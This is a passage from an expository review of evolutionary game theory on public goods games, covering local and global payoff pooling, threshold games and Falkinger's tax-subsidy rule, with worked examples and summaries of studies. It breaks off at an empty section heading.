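Local pooling reduces income differences only within a group. If everyone pays into the pool, a free rider's lead over contributors falls from 1 to 1 − p. Pooling within the group does not change its average income, which is (r − 1)k/n when the group has k contributors. Differences between groups therefore remain, and they benefit players in groups with many contributors.

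For a player whose five groups contain K contributions in all, counting their own, the final payoff under local pooling is:

K(r − p)/n for a free rider, and K(r − p)/n − 5(1 − p) for a contributor

Two situations from the earlier example with r = 3 show the effect. At a straight front, the contributor's groups contain 18 contributions and the opposing free rider's contain 7. Around a lone free rider in a block of contributors, the free rider's groups contain 20 contributions and each adjacent contributor's contain 23. The table lists the contributor's payoff minus the free rider's in each situation.

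| Pooled share | Front, local pooling | Front, global pooling | Lone free rider, local pooling | Lone free rider, global pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | −3.20 | −3.20 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.80 | −1.00 | −1.60 |
| 0.8 | 3.84 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 4.40 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |

Global pooling shrinks all payoff differences towards zero. Local pooling increases contributors' lead over free riders at the boundary between them. Once players pool more than about 73% of their income locally, even a lone free rider surrounded by contributors earns less than they do, so free riding cannot take hold inside a cluster. This happens because a contributor adds to all five of their own groups, while a neighbouring free rider belongs to only two of those groups. Local pooling reduces the personal cost of contributing, which makes this difference in surroundings matter more.

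When players pool everything, a neighbour's payoff depends only on the number of contributors in that neighbour's groups. A player who copies high earners is in effect copying members of successful groups. In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied players who do this deliberately. Each player first chooses one of their own groups, then someone in it to copy. Under one rule, players choose the group at random and favour its high earners. Under another, they favour groups with a high average payoff and then copy any member. Under a third, they favour high payoffs at both steps.

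Copying successful groups helped contributors most. Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 24 real networks, including co-authorship and email networks. In the five networks of political collaboration, contributors outnumbered free riders on average once r/n exceeded 0.10 if players copied successful groups, 0.85 if they considered both group and individual success, and 1.21 if they copied successful individuals. When players could also copy each other's rules, contributors were most likely to adopt the group rule. Local pooling differs from the group rule because a player's payoff on the lattice combines results from five groups, but it pushes players who copy successful individuals in the same direction without requiring them to know how any group performed.

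A comparison by Wu and Yang also shows the importance of compact clusters. They simulated the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on a lattice, with players giving part of their payoffs to their neighbours. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer that the other shovelled but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Cooperators form dense clusters in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the snowdrift game they form thin, branching filaments with many defectors alongside.

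Without sharing, about 56% of players cooperated at a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.038 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.35 in the snowdrift game. When players shared half of their payoffs, the same level of cooperation was possible at a ratio of 0.65 in both games. Sharing therefore raised this ratio about 17-fold in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators formed dense clusters, but less than twofold in the snowdrift game, where they formed filaments.

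### Players who made a loss

The derivations above assume that everyone pays the tax, but in the simulations players with a loss are exempt. This exemption works against contributors, the only players who can make a loss, because if the tax covered losses, the pool would refund part of each one.

Under local pooling, a contributor makes a loss whenever r/n times the number of contributors in the group is less than 1. In such a group, the free riders' lead is not 1 − p but:

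1 − p × (r/n) × (number of contributors in the group)

At r/n = 0.35, contributors took over the lattice when players pooled everything. Full pooling should leave no payoff gap between contributors and free riders within a group, and it leaves none when there are three or more contributors. But free riders still lead by 0.30 when there are two contributors and by 0.65 when there is one. The statement by Pei and colleagues that the gap is 1 − p holds only in groups where contributors get back more than they put in.

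Exempting losses from the pool makes it much harder for contributors to get started. With r = 3 and complete local pooling, a lone contributor among free riders would end 1.20 ahead of each neighbour if the pool covered losses, but ends 0.56 behind with the exemption. This did not prevent cooperation in the simulations, because half of the players began as contributors and many of those had contributing neighbours.

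Global pooling has the same problem in a different form. Suppose r is 4 and a lone contributor sits among free riders. The contributor puts in five tokens and gets back 4, for a loss of 1, while each neighbouring free rider earns 1.6, so the gap is 2.6. A 90% tax on everyone, with refunds for losses, would reduce the gap to 0.26. If the contributor is exempt, the gap is 1.16, because the tax removes most of the free rider's income but none of the contributor's loss. For contributors in clusters, the tax removes the full 90% of their lead over neighbouring free riders. The tax therefore weakens selection much more where contributors do well than where they do badly. With r below 5, global pooling is worse for contributors than the comparison with weaker selection implies. With r at 5 or above, no one makes a loss and the comparison is exact.

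The two schemes also differ in what they tax. Local pooling taxes each game separately, so a contributor who loses in one group and gains in another pays tax on the gain and gets nothing for the loss. Global pooling taxes the total payoff from all five games. This makes the effect of pool size harder to separate from the effect of the tax base in the simulations.

### Imitators and payoff maximisers

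Under global pooling, a player who calculates their own best choice may behave differently from one who imitates. The return on contributing follows as it did for a single group, except that a player in a population of N gets back p/N of the increase in total income instead of p/n:

(1 − p)(r/n − 1) + (p/N)(r − 1)

It is positive when:

p > N(n − r) / [N(n − r) + n(r − 1)]

With N equal to n, this reduces to the threshold for sharing within a single group, (n − r)/(n − 1). For groups of five and r = 3, it simplifies to N/(N + 5):

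| Population sharing one pool | Contributing pays above this p | Return on contributing at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.952 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.9995 | 0.0002 |

A payoff maximiser would contribute if the global tax were high enough, because the tax would leave almost nothing to gain from keeping a token. In a population the size of the lattice, however, the tax would have to exceed 99.95%, and the gain from contributing would be 0.02% of a token.

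An imitator never reaches such a threshold, because imitators respond to relative payoff. Global pooling multiplies the payoff difference between any two players by 1 − p, so it cannot move a player who was behind into the lead. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) refers to a result that Schaffer published in the late 1980s about strategies that are stable in a finite population, meaning that a lone deviator cannot earn more than the others. In a symmetric two-player game, these strategies are exactly the equilibria of a different game in which each player tries to earn more than the opponent. Global pooling therefore does not change who wins that game.

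The difference matters most in small populations. Suppose that 20 people play in random groups of five with r = 3, and that all of them share one pool that takes 90% of their payoffs. Anyone who switches to contributing gains 0.05 tokens, so payoff maximisers would contribute. But contributors earn 0.05 tokens less than free riders on average, so people who copy high earners would stop contributing.

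*Evolutionary network games* (2014) reports an extreme case of this in a different game that has no tax. In the best-shot game, one contributor is enough to provide the benefit for a whole neighbourhood. A free rider next to a contributor always earns more than the contributor, so if players copy only those who earn more, contributors sometimes copy free riders but free riders never copy contributors. The population ends with no contributors, even though each player would then be better off contributing. However, everyone ends up contributing if the probability of copying a worse-off neighbour by mistake is greater than the cost of contributing.

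Real people probably fall between the two types. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 participants played a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds with their four neighbours on 4-by-4 grids. All of them saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw their neighbours' earnings. Those 80 were more likely to change their choice when a neighbour had earned more, and the tendency grew with the gap in earnings. This fits the imitation formula, although Grujić and Lenaerts note that it might also reflect an emotional reaction to falling behind.

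However, imitation did not lead to the clusters of cooperators that form on simulated lattices. Cooperation started at 50% and fell to about 30% within ten rounds, whether or not people saw their neighbours' earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts had expected 45% to 60%, based on an earlier experiment with fixed networks. Their grids had only 16 players, which leaves little room for a cluster, so the result is weak evidence about larger populations, but it is still a reason not to expect the simulated percentages among people.

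The evidence that people maximise their earnings is no stronger. Before their main experiment, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had all participants play a public goods game with computers. Contributing lost them money and could benefit no other person, yet 82% contributed something and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. When the test was repeated after the main experiment, participants who had seen their earnings between rounds improved most. People seem to learn what pays by trial and error, and the return on contributing under a large global pool is far too small to discover this way.

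### Neighbours or strangers as recipients

The lattice simulations changed the size of the pool and the tax base together. *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, by Pinheiro and Santos, is a cleaner test of who should receive the money. Its players face a prisoner's dilemma rather than a public goods game. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns T, between 1 and 2, and the cooperator loses T − 1. After playing with all their neighbours, players pay a share α of their earnings above a threshold θ. The proceeds go to a "beneficiary set" of players that never includes the payer.

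With just two players, each is the other's only beneficiary. When one defects, the defector pays α(T − θ) and the cooperator receives it. Cooperating becomes the better choice, whatever the other player does, when the tax exceeds:

(T − 1)/(T − θ)

If T is 1.5 and θ is 0.5, for example, the critical tax is 50%. Redistribution reduces the defector's payoff from 1.5 to 1, which is what it would have earned by cooperating, and the cooperator's loss from 0.5 to 0, which is what it would have earned by defecting. A higher threshold exempts more income, so the critical tax rises from 33% with no threshold to 83% with a threshold of 0.9.

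The simulations of larger networks use populations of 1,000 with four neighbours per player on average. In one type of network everyone has the same number of neighbours, and in the other a few hubs have very many. When the tax went to direct neighbours, higher taxes led to more cooperation in both types. With hubs, for every value of T, some tax rate produced full cooperation. Networks without hubs needed higher rates. Adding further tax brackets, with higher rates for higher incomes, hardly changed the results.

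Pinheiro and Santos then gave each player's tax to randomly chosen people. Each payer had as many recipients as neighbours, and the rules for collecting and dividing the money stayed the same. Cooperation fell drastically in both networks. When successful cooperators' taxes go to their neighbours, the money is likely to stay among cooperators, but a random recipient may well be a defector elsewhere in the network. As with global pooling, the tax still reduces high incomes but does not return the money to the neighbourhoods where cooperation produced it.

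Pinheiro and Santos also widened the circle of recipients from direct neighbours to everyone within four links, and cooperation fell with each step. In the network without hubs, a player has at most 160 others within four links, a small part of the population, so sharing can lose its effect before it becomes global. This test is less clean than the one with random recipients because the number of recipients grows with the distance, as they point out. A population-wide pool can do better than local sharing when a public good needs a minimum number of contributors.

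### Slower change and smaller inequality

Local sharing takes time to work. Pinheiro and Santos measured how long populations that began half and half took to reach a state in which everyone cooperated or everyone defected. Where redistribution made cooperation possible, this could take two orders of magnitude longer, or roughly a hundred times as many generations. (An earlier version of the paper put the increase at one order of magnitude.)

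The longest delays occurred near the boundary between the tax rates at which cooperators won and those at which defectors won. This makes sense, because the two types do about equally well there and imitation barely favors either one. A tax somewhat above the minimum shortened the wait. A government or platform that sets the lowest rate that works in theory might therefore see no improvement for a long time and could wrongly conclude that the scheme had failed. Players in the simulations also cannot opt out while they wait.

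The same scheme can make payoffs much more equal. Pinheiro and Santos looked at networks with hubs after cooperators had taken over. All players there cooperate, but hubs play more games and earn more. With a high tax rate and a high threshold, redistribution cut the variance of payoffs to as little as 7% of its level before the tax. A high threshold concentrated the tax on the richest players and reduced inequality more, but a low one allowed cooperation to evolve at higher values of T.

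## Public goods that need a minimum number of contributors

In the games described so far, every contributed token increases the payout. Many real projects yield nothing until enough people join in. For example, a hunting party too small to surround its prey catches nothing. Economists model such projects as threshold public goods games. In one model with thresholds, global pooling helps contributors more than local pooling does, which is the reverse of the lattice result.

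### The decisive player

In the earlier example of five players with one token each and r = 3, suppose the pot pays out only if at least three players contribute. If fewer do, contributors lose their tokens and free riders keep theirs.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free riding | Return on contributing | Return if players pool half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
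| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Without a threshold, free riding was better in every row. With the threshold, a player with exactly two contributing partners gains 0.8 by contributing, because that third contribution meets the threshold. The game therefore has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, nobody contributes, because a lone contributor would waste a token. In the other, exactly three players contribute, because none of the three gains by stopping and neither of the other two gains by joining.

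This makes the game partly a coordination problem, since the group has to settle on the better equilibrium and on who contributes. The free-rider problem remains, because the three contributors earn 1.8 each while the two free riders earn 2.8 each. Games with more choices have many more equilibria. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* studies six players who each invest 0, 1 or 2 units in each of ten rounds, and who risk losing whatever they kept if the group misses its target. Any set of investments that adds up exactly to the target is an equilibrium, as long as no player invests too much.

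De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, analyses when contributors can survive in a large population that forms groups at random. If enough members contribute, everyone in the group receives a benefit of 1, and further contributors add nothing. Each contributor bears a cost between 0 and 1 whether or not the group succeeds. A player gains on average by contributing if the probability that their contribution is decisive is higher than the cost.

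A higher threshold can make cooperation easier, because a player is least likely to be decisive when the threshold is intermediate. In groups of five, the probability of being decisive can reach 0.42 if the threshold is two or four, but only 0.375 if it is three. At a cost of 0.4, contributors can therefore survive if the group needs four of them, but not if it needs three.

Contribution also needs enough contributors at the start to spread. De Jaegher shows that whenever the threshold is above one, a population of free riders stays that way. If all five members of a group must contribute and the cost is 0.4, contributors spread only if they already make up about 80% of the population. *Dying to cooperate* summarises a related result from earlier models, in which cooperation rises to meet a threshold within reach and falls when the next one is out of reach.

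### How pooling changes the threshold game

Equal-split pooling still works as a tax on uncontributed tokens when there is a threshold. Pooling a share p of payoffs among n players adds p(n − 1)/n to the return on contributing, or 0.8p in the five-player example, whatever the others do. If the players pool half of their payoffs, a player whose contribution is decisive gains 1.2 instead of 0.8. Contributing costs 0.6 instead of 1 if the threshold is missed, and nothing if it would have been met anyway.

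A player who contributes alone loses 0.2 even under complete pooling, so pooling cannot remove the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Without a threshold, any pooled share above 0.5 would remove it.

But if some players already contribute, a threshold can reduce the amount of pooling needed. Suppose a large population forms groups of five at random and players imitate high earners. Without pooling, contributors earn less than free riders on average whatever the mixture, and the gap is smallest, at 0.09 tokens, when about 60% contribute. A pooled share of 0.12 closes this gap. Above that, the outcome depends on where the population starts:

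| Pooled share | Contributors spread if their share starts above | Share of contributors in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1 |

More pooling mainly reduces the number of contributors needed at the start. A scheme that fails in a population of free riders might therefore work once a campaign has persuaded a third of them to contribute.

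### Separate local and global goods

Jinming Du and Baokui Wang, who had worked with Pei on the lattice study, later compared local and global pooling in a game with two thresholds. Du and Wang (2018), in *Evolution of Global Cooperation in Multi-Level Threshold Public Goods Games*, divide 100 players into 20 groups of five. Each player has one token and three options:

- keep it
- put it into a local account, which doubles it and splits the result among the five group members
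- put it into a global account, which triples it and splits the result among all 100 players

A token returns 0.4 to its owner from the local account and 0.03 from the global one, so both contributions cost the player money.

Each account has a threshold number of contributors, which in the main example is one for each group's local account and 54 for the global account. If the global account falls short, everyone in the population loses everything with probability 0.8. If a local account falls short, the members of that group face the same risk. Nobody can contribute to both accounts, so a population in which everyone makes the same choice always misses at least one threshold. Expected payoffs are 0.6 if everyone contributes globally, 0.4 if everyone contributes locally and 0.04 if everyone keeps their token.

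After local or global equal-split pooling, players imitate each other, mostly within their group, by the usual formula with a selection strength of 0.005. Players switch strategy at random so rarely that a new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so Du and Wang can calculate how much of the time the population consists entirely of one type.

They report that both kinds of pooling promote global contributions, and that global pooling does so more strongly. Local pooling also favours local contributors, whereas global pooling reduces their share. Putting the settings of the main example into their formulas shows how large the changes are:

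| Type that fills the population | No pooling | Complete local pooling | Complete global pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global contributors | 31.6% | 31.9% | 33.3% |
| Local contributors | 34.1% | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Free riders | 34.3% | 33.0% | 33.3% |

Global pooling helps global contributors, as Du and Wang describe, but the effect is tiny. If payoffs had no influence, each type would fill the population a third of the time. Global contributors start slightly below a third, and complete global pooling raises them to exactly a third because it gives everyone the same payoff. Du and Wang note that the population then drifts at random.

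According to the abstract, pooling also "sharply" shortens the time until global contributors take over. By the same formulas, complete global pooling shortens it by about 3% if everyone starts as a free rider and 5% if everyone starts as a local contributor. Complete local pooling shortens it by 1% or less. These reductions are small mainly because selection is very weak. When a player sees someone who earns a full token more than they do, they copy that person with probability 0.501.

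Du and Wang also varied the thresholds while players pooled half of their payoffs. A higher global threshold led to more global contributors, and a higher local threshold led to more local ones, with little effect on global contributions. More global pooling reduced the share of local contributors when the global threshold was low and increased it when the threshold was high. At intermediate thresholds, their share first rose and then fell. Du and Wang take this as a sign that taxes should have a limit, beyond which people might lose their enthusiasm for investing. However, the model doesn't include enthusiasm, since its players respond only to differences in payoff, and all shares must approach one third as global pooling becomes complete.

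### Why global pooling helps here and hurts on the lattice

Du and Wang explain their result mainly by the narrower gap between global contributors' payoffs and everyone else's. They also suggest that sharing wealth with the whole population brings people closer together and so makes them more inclined to cooperate. The formulas support the first explanation but contain nothing that corresponds to the second.

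Global pooling weakens selection in both models, which hurts a strategy that was winning and helps one that was losing. On the lattice, it reduces the advantage that contributors gain by clustering. Global contributors in Du and Wang's model have no such advantage, because the global account pays everyone the same amount. Before any disaster, a group of global contributors therefore always has one token per player less than a group of free riders.

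The reach of the public good therefore seems to be the most important difference between the models. The results for local contributors support this. The good they produce stays within the group, as it does on the lattice, and in the main example they gain from local pooling and lose from global pooling.

Local pooling also does little for global contributors because of how far the good reaches. When a global contributor first appears in a group of free riders, pooling narrows the payoff gap between them. But once a group consists only of global contributors, its members all have the same payoff and pooling changes nothing. In Du and Wang's equations, the gap to a group of free riders stays at one token, and global contributors still have to overcome it to spread from group to group.

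The threshold has less effect than one might expect, because these players imitate. Suppose that 53 players contribute globally and one more is deciding. Leaving the local risk aside, that player can expect 0.52 by keeping the token and 1.62 by contributing, so a player who calculates would contribute. But the 54th contribution also saves every free rider from disaster, and each of them then has 2.62, so an imitator copies them. Du and Wang describe a high global threshold as turning the dilemma into a coordination game, which is true for players who calculate. For imitators, a higher threshold mostly makes disaster more common, which reduces the free riders' lead because disaster leaves everyone with nothing, as Du and Wang also note.

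Other differences probably matter less. The lattice simulations used the same imitation formula, but with selection 400 times stronger, fixed neighbours and no random switches. Stronger selection in Du and Wang's model would probably increase the effect of global pooling by pushing global contributors further below a third at the start, but complete pooling would still bring them to exactly one third. Nobody in the threshold model can make a loss, so the exemption for losses, which worked against contributors on the lattice, does not apply.

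### Players who compare payoffs with an aspiration

Xia (2021), in *The characteristics of average abundance function with mutation*, combines local equal-split pooling with a threshold and a different rule for changing strategy. Players compare their payoff with an aspiration level, the payoff they consider satisfactory, rather than with what others earn. The further their payoff falls below that level, the more likely they are to switch. Players also sometimes switch at random, which Xia calls mutation. The "average abundance" in the title is the expected share of contributors in the long run.

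Groups of n players form at random, and the pot pays out if at least m of them contribute. Let k be the number of contributors in a group, and let each player start with one token. The payoffs are:

| | Before pooling | After pooling a share p |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor, k at least m | rk/n | (r − p)k/n + p |
| Free rider, k at least m | rk/n + 1 | (r − p)k/n + 1 |
| Anyone, k below m | 0 | 0 |

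When the threshold is met, pooling narrows the gap within a group from 1 to 1 − p, as in the ordinary game. The last row is unusual because free riders lose the token they kept if the group falls short, so contributing to a failed group leaves a player no worse off than keeping the token. In the stag hunt that *Generalized Social Dilemmas* describes, by contrast, contributors always pay their cost and free riders pay nothing when the group fails.

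In the five-player example with a threshold of three, Xia's definition raises the decisive player's gain from 0.8 to 1.8 without pooling, and to 2.0 if players pool half. It also removes the penalty for contributing too early. If this population imitated high earners, contributors would spread from any positive starting share to about 78% without pooling, whereas they would die out under the usual definition.

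For weak selection, Xia derives a formula in which the share of contributors is one half plus a term proportional to the selection strength. This term is positive if contributing earns more on average than not contributing when the other members are equally likely to do either. It rises linearly with the pooled share, so more pooling always means more contributors. If one contributor is enough, n is 15 and r is 8, the share of contributors passes one half at a pooled share of about 0.5, which matches the threshold (n − r)/(n − 1) from the ordinary game. Xia's numerical work does not test this relationship, because it keeps the pooled share at 0.25 throughout and leaves other values to future research.

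The formula also gives the critical r, above which contributors make up more than half of the population. The table lists this value for groups of 15. The last column applies the formula to the usual game, in which free riders keep their token if the group fails.

| Contributors needed | Critical r, no pooling | Critical r, p = 0.25 | Critical r, p = 0.25, free riders keep their token |
|---|---|---|---|
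| 2 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 42 |

With Xia's payoffs, a high threshold seems to make cooperation very easy. If a group of 15 needs 12 contributors, contributors are in the majority even when r is below 1 and most of what they put in is lost. The last column shows that this result depends on the payoff definition. If free riders keep their token, r would have to be 42, far above the group size, for contributors to be in the majority, so a group that needs 12 contributors would do worse than one that needs 8. Intermediate thresholds do best in that column, contrary to De Jaegher's result, because weak selection keeps the population close to half contributors, and a player is then most often decisive when the threshold is near half the group.

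Xia's numerical results for r = 8 depend on selection strength. At a strength of 0.5, the share of contributors rises with the threshold until the group needs 9 contributors and then falls. At strengths of 4 and 9, it rises throughout. Xia explains the rise by noting that a higher threshold requires more contributors for the game to continue, but much of it probably occurs because contributors lose nothing when the group misses the threshold.

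A larger r helps contributors when selection is weak. When selection is strong, the effect depends on the threshold. If the group needs 10 contributors, their share rises until r is about 4, then falls back towards one half. If it needs only 4 contributors, their share first falls, then recovers and stays at one half once r is above about 4. At high r, nearly everyone earns more than they aspire to, so players switch only at random, which moves the population towards an even split. A share of one half in these results can therefore mean that players are satisfied, whether or not they contribute.

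## Taxing below-average and subsidising above-average contributions

The pools described so far take a share of each player's payoff, regardless of what the player contributed. Falkinger's rule bases taxes and subsidies on the contributions themselves. The two approaches give the same payoffs in the linear game, but they differ when each further token a player keeps is worth less than the one before. Economists have also tested Falkinger's rule with people in games of that kind.

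### How the rule works

Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, suggested that the government reward and penalise people for deviating from the average contribution. In the version that experimenters use, each player gets:

transfer = β × (own contribution − average contribution of the other players)

A negative transfer is a tax. The designer chooses only the rate β. (In the imitation formula, the same letter stood for the selection strength, which has nothing to do with this rate.)

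Suppose three players contribute 10, 4 and 1 tokens, and β is 0.5. The player who gave 10 receives 0.5 × (10 − 2.5) = 3.75 tokens, because the other two gave 2.5 on average. The player who gave 4 pays 0.5 × (5.5 − 4) = 0.75 tokens, and the player who gave 1 pays 0.5 × (7 − 1) = 3 tokens. These two payments add up to the 3.75 tokens that the largest contributor receives.

This balance holds for any contributions. Let C be the group's total and c one player's contribution. The other players gave (C − c)/(n − 1) on average. Adding this up over all n players gives (nC − C)/(n − 1), which is C. The contributions also add up to C, so the transfers sum to β × (C − C) = 0. The scheme therefore never needs outside money or leaves a surplus.

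A player's own contribution does not affect the others' average, so one more token raises the transfer by β. The return on contributing becomes:

r/n − 1 + β

Contributing more raises a player's own payoff when the tax and subsidy rate β is above 1 − r/n, which is 0.4 with five players and r = 3. The condition does not depend on what the others do, so above this rate a player's best choice is always to contribute everything. As with pooling, a larger group needs a higher rate if the good is diluted. With r = 3, the threshold is 0.7 for ten players and 0.97 for a hundred.

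An ordinary subsidy that everyone pays for equally has the same effect. Suppose the government pays s per contributed token and charges each player an equal share of the cost. A player who contributes c then gains s × (c − C/n), which rewards them for exceeding the group's average, C/n. Each extra token earns the player s but adds s/n to their tax bill, so the net reward is s(n − 1)/n. Falkinger claims that his scheme works "even if individuals see through the government budget constraint", that is, even if they realise that their taxes pay for the subsidies.

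### Why equal-split pooling is the same rule

Equal-split pooling changes a player's payoff by p times the difference between the group's average payoff and the player's own. If endowments are equal, payoffs in a group differ only because contributions differ, since the pot pays everyone the same. A player who contributed one token more than average therefore earned exactly one token less than average. The transfer from pooling is:

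p × (c − C/n)

The average C/n includes the player's own contribution. If A is the average of the others, then C = c + (n − 1)A, and c − C/n equals (n − 1)/n × (c − A). The transfer becomes:

p(n − 1)/n × (c − A)

This is Falkinger's rule with β = p(n − 1)/n. Under pooling, contributing is profitable when p is above (n − r)/(n − 1). Substituting that value into the formula gives β = 1 − r/n, which is the threshold under Falkinger's rule.

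With n = 5 and r = 3, pooling half of all payoffs corresponds to β = 0.4. The next table applies Falkinger's rule at that rate to groups in which some players contribute their one token and the rest keep it:

| Contributors in the group | Subsidy to each contributor | Tax on each free rider | Contributor's final payoff | Free rider's final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
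| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

With four contributors, the payoffs are 2.5 and 3.0 tokens, the same as in the earlier example of pooling half of the payoffs, and the other rows match pooling too. A flat tax with equal payouts therefore in effect taxes free riders and subsidises contributors, without anyone having to record who contributed.

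If some players start with more tokens than others, pooling also redistributes part of the extra endowment, whereas Falkinger's rule does not. The return on contributing is the same under both rules.

Falkinger's rule can also redistribute more than pooling can. Pooling all payoffs corresponds to β = (n − 1)/n, or 0.8 in a group of five, and at that rate free riders and contributors in the same group earn the same. At a rate of 0.9, contributors earn 0.125 tokens more than free riders in their own group. Players who copy the most successful member of their group would then copy contributors, which never happens under pooling.

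A rate that high can lead players to contribute even when doing so makes the group worse off. At β = 0.9, each of five self-interested players would gain by contributing a token even if r were only 0.8, and all five would end up with 0.8 instead of 1. At β = (n − 1)/n, as under complete pooling, a player gains from contributing exactly when the group does, so a designer who does not know r can safely use that rate.

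### Players who keep some and give some

In the linear game, a self-interested player contributes either everything or nothing. In many real cases, people keep some of their money and contribute the rest, because the first money they keep pays for necessities and the last for things they would hardly miss. *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment* (Bracht, Figuières and Ratto, 2004) uses a game in which each extra unit of money kept is worth less than the one before, adapted from an earlier experiment by Falkinger and others.

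Each player has 50 points. Every point contributed gives one point to each member of the group, including the contributor. The c points that a player keeps are worth 5c − c²/20, so the value of keeping one more point is 5 − c/10, which falls from 5 to 0 as c rises from 0 to 50. A self-interested player keeps points until keeping another is worth no more than the 1 point they would get back by contributing it. This happens at c = 40, so a self-interested player contributes 10 points whatever the others do.

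The group would earn more if its members contributed more. In a pair, each contributed point produces 2 points in total, so the group earns the most when each player keeps 30 points and contributes 20. In a group of four, each contributed point produces 4 points in total, and the best contribution is 40 each.

Under Falkinger's rule, a contributor gets β of each contributed point back, so contributing one point reduces private spending by only 1 − β. Players now contribute until (1 − β)(5 − c/10) = 1. In equilibrium they all give the same amount, no money changes hands, and each contribution is:

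10/(1 − β)

For a pair, this is 15 points at β = 1/3, 19 at β = 9/19, and 20, the efficient amount, at β = 1/2. For a group of four, it is 30 at β = 2/3 and 40, the efficient amount, at β = 3/4. In both cases, the rate that gives the efficient amount is (n − 1)/n, where n is the group size.

When the transfer equals c − C/n, the player's own contribution minus the group average, every player ends up paying the average, whoever made the contributions. Each extra point contributed therefore costs every member 1/n of a point. If the players are identical, each also gets 1/n of the total benefit, so the choice that is best for each player is also best for the group. If players value private spending differently but all contribute something, each is willing to give up 1/n of a point for one more point of the public good. These amounts add up to one point, which meets the economist Paul Samuelson's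 condition for an efficient supply. To set the transfer, the designer needs to know the number of players but not their preferences.

Setting β to exactly (n − 1)/n creates a different problem, because the transfers even out what everyone pays and players then care only about the total. In a pair with β = 1/2, any two contributions that add up to 40 form an equilibrium, such as 20 and 20, or 40 and 0. Both players always end with 30 points of private spending, but they have to reach the total without knowing what the other will do. With a rate slightly below one half, the only equilibrium is for both to give slightly less than 20. More generally, Brunner and Falkinger show in *Taxation in an economy with private provision of public goods* that under linear tax-subsidy schemes, an efficient equilibrium in which everybody contributes is usually not the only one.

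Bracht and colleagues consider the rule less attractive in linear games because the designer would have to know the players' preferences. The designer needs that knowledge only to set the lowest rate that works, 1 − r/n, and can use a higher rate instead. In Bracht and colleagues' linear example, a kept point is worth between 1 and 2 times as much to a player as a contributed one, and a rate of one half makes contributing worthwhile for every value in that range. The linear game also has no problem with multiple equilibria at that rate, because each player strictly prefers to contribute everything.

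### The first experiments with the rule

Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000), in *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods*, tested the rule against control games in which participants had strong incentives to free ride. They varied group size and payoff functions. Three settings had linear payoffs, and a fourth used the game with diminishing private value, in groups of four with β = 2/3. In the fourth setting, the rule raises the predicted contribution from 10 to 30 points per player and the predicted payoff from 160 to 200. The highest payoff the group could reach is 205, so in theory this rate achieves about nine tenths of the possible gain.

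Contributions rose as soon as the experimenters introduced the rule, and Falkinger and colleagues describe the resulting efficiency gains as "immediate and large" in many settings. They also found that the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour rather well under the rule, whereas in the plain linear game people give much more than it predicts.

It was not obvious that people would find the equilibrium. In the four-player game, suppose everyone begins by giving 10 points, the best choice without the rule. Once the rule applies, the best reply to three partners who give 10 is to give all 50, and the best reply to three who give 50 is to give nothing. Players who always chose the best reply to the previous round would swing between giving nothing and giving all 50. Actual behaviour fit the prediction well, which suggests that people adjust more cautiously.

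### Letting players subsidise each other

Falkinger's rule needs an authority that sets the rate and collects the tax. Under the compensation mechanism, which the economist Hal Varian named, the players set the incentives themselves. Bracht and colleagues used its simplest form, which Danziger and Schnytzer proposed in 1991. Each round has two stages:

1. Each player offers to pay a percentage of the other's contribution.
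2. Both players see the offers and then decide how much to contribute.

If one player offers to pay 30% of the other's contribution and the other contributes 20 points, the first pays the second 6 points. The payments are budget-balanced because one player receives whatever the other pays.

An offer of s from the partner reduces the cost of contributing one point to 1 − s, so offers of one half have the same effect as Falkinger's rule at β = 1/2. Bracht and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium in which both players offer one half and then contribute a total of 40. They call this a "liberal" solution, since players who offer nothing pay nothing, and Falkinger's rule a "coercion" solution, since nobody can opt out of it.

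In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian, which Bracht and colleagues cite, subsidies of this kind raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma from one third to two thirds. The public goods game is harder, however. Each player makes two decisions, and the first requires predicting how the partner will react in the second. The players also face the same coordination problem as under Falkinger's rule at β = 1/2, because any pair of contributions that adds up to 40 is an equilibrium.

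Another weakness of the equilibrium is that self-interest gives players little reason to keep their offers at one half. If a player lowers their offer below one half while the partner keeps offering half, the partner stops contributing. The player can then contribute all 40 points alone, get half of the cost back from the partner, and end up with the same 145 points as before.

### How pairs of students behaved

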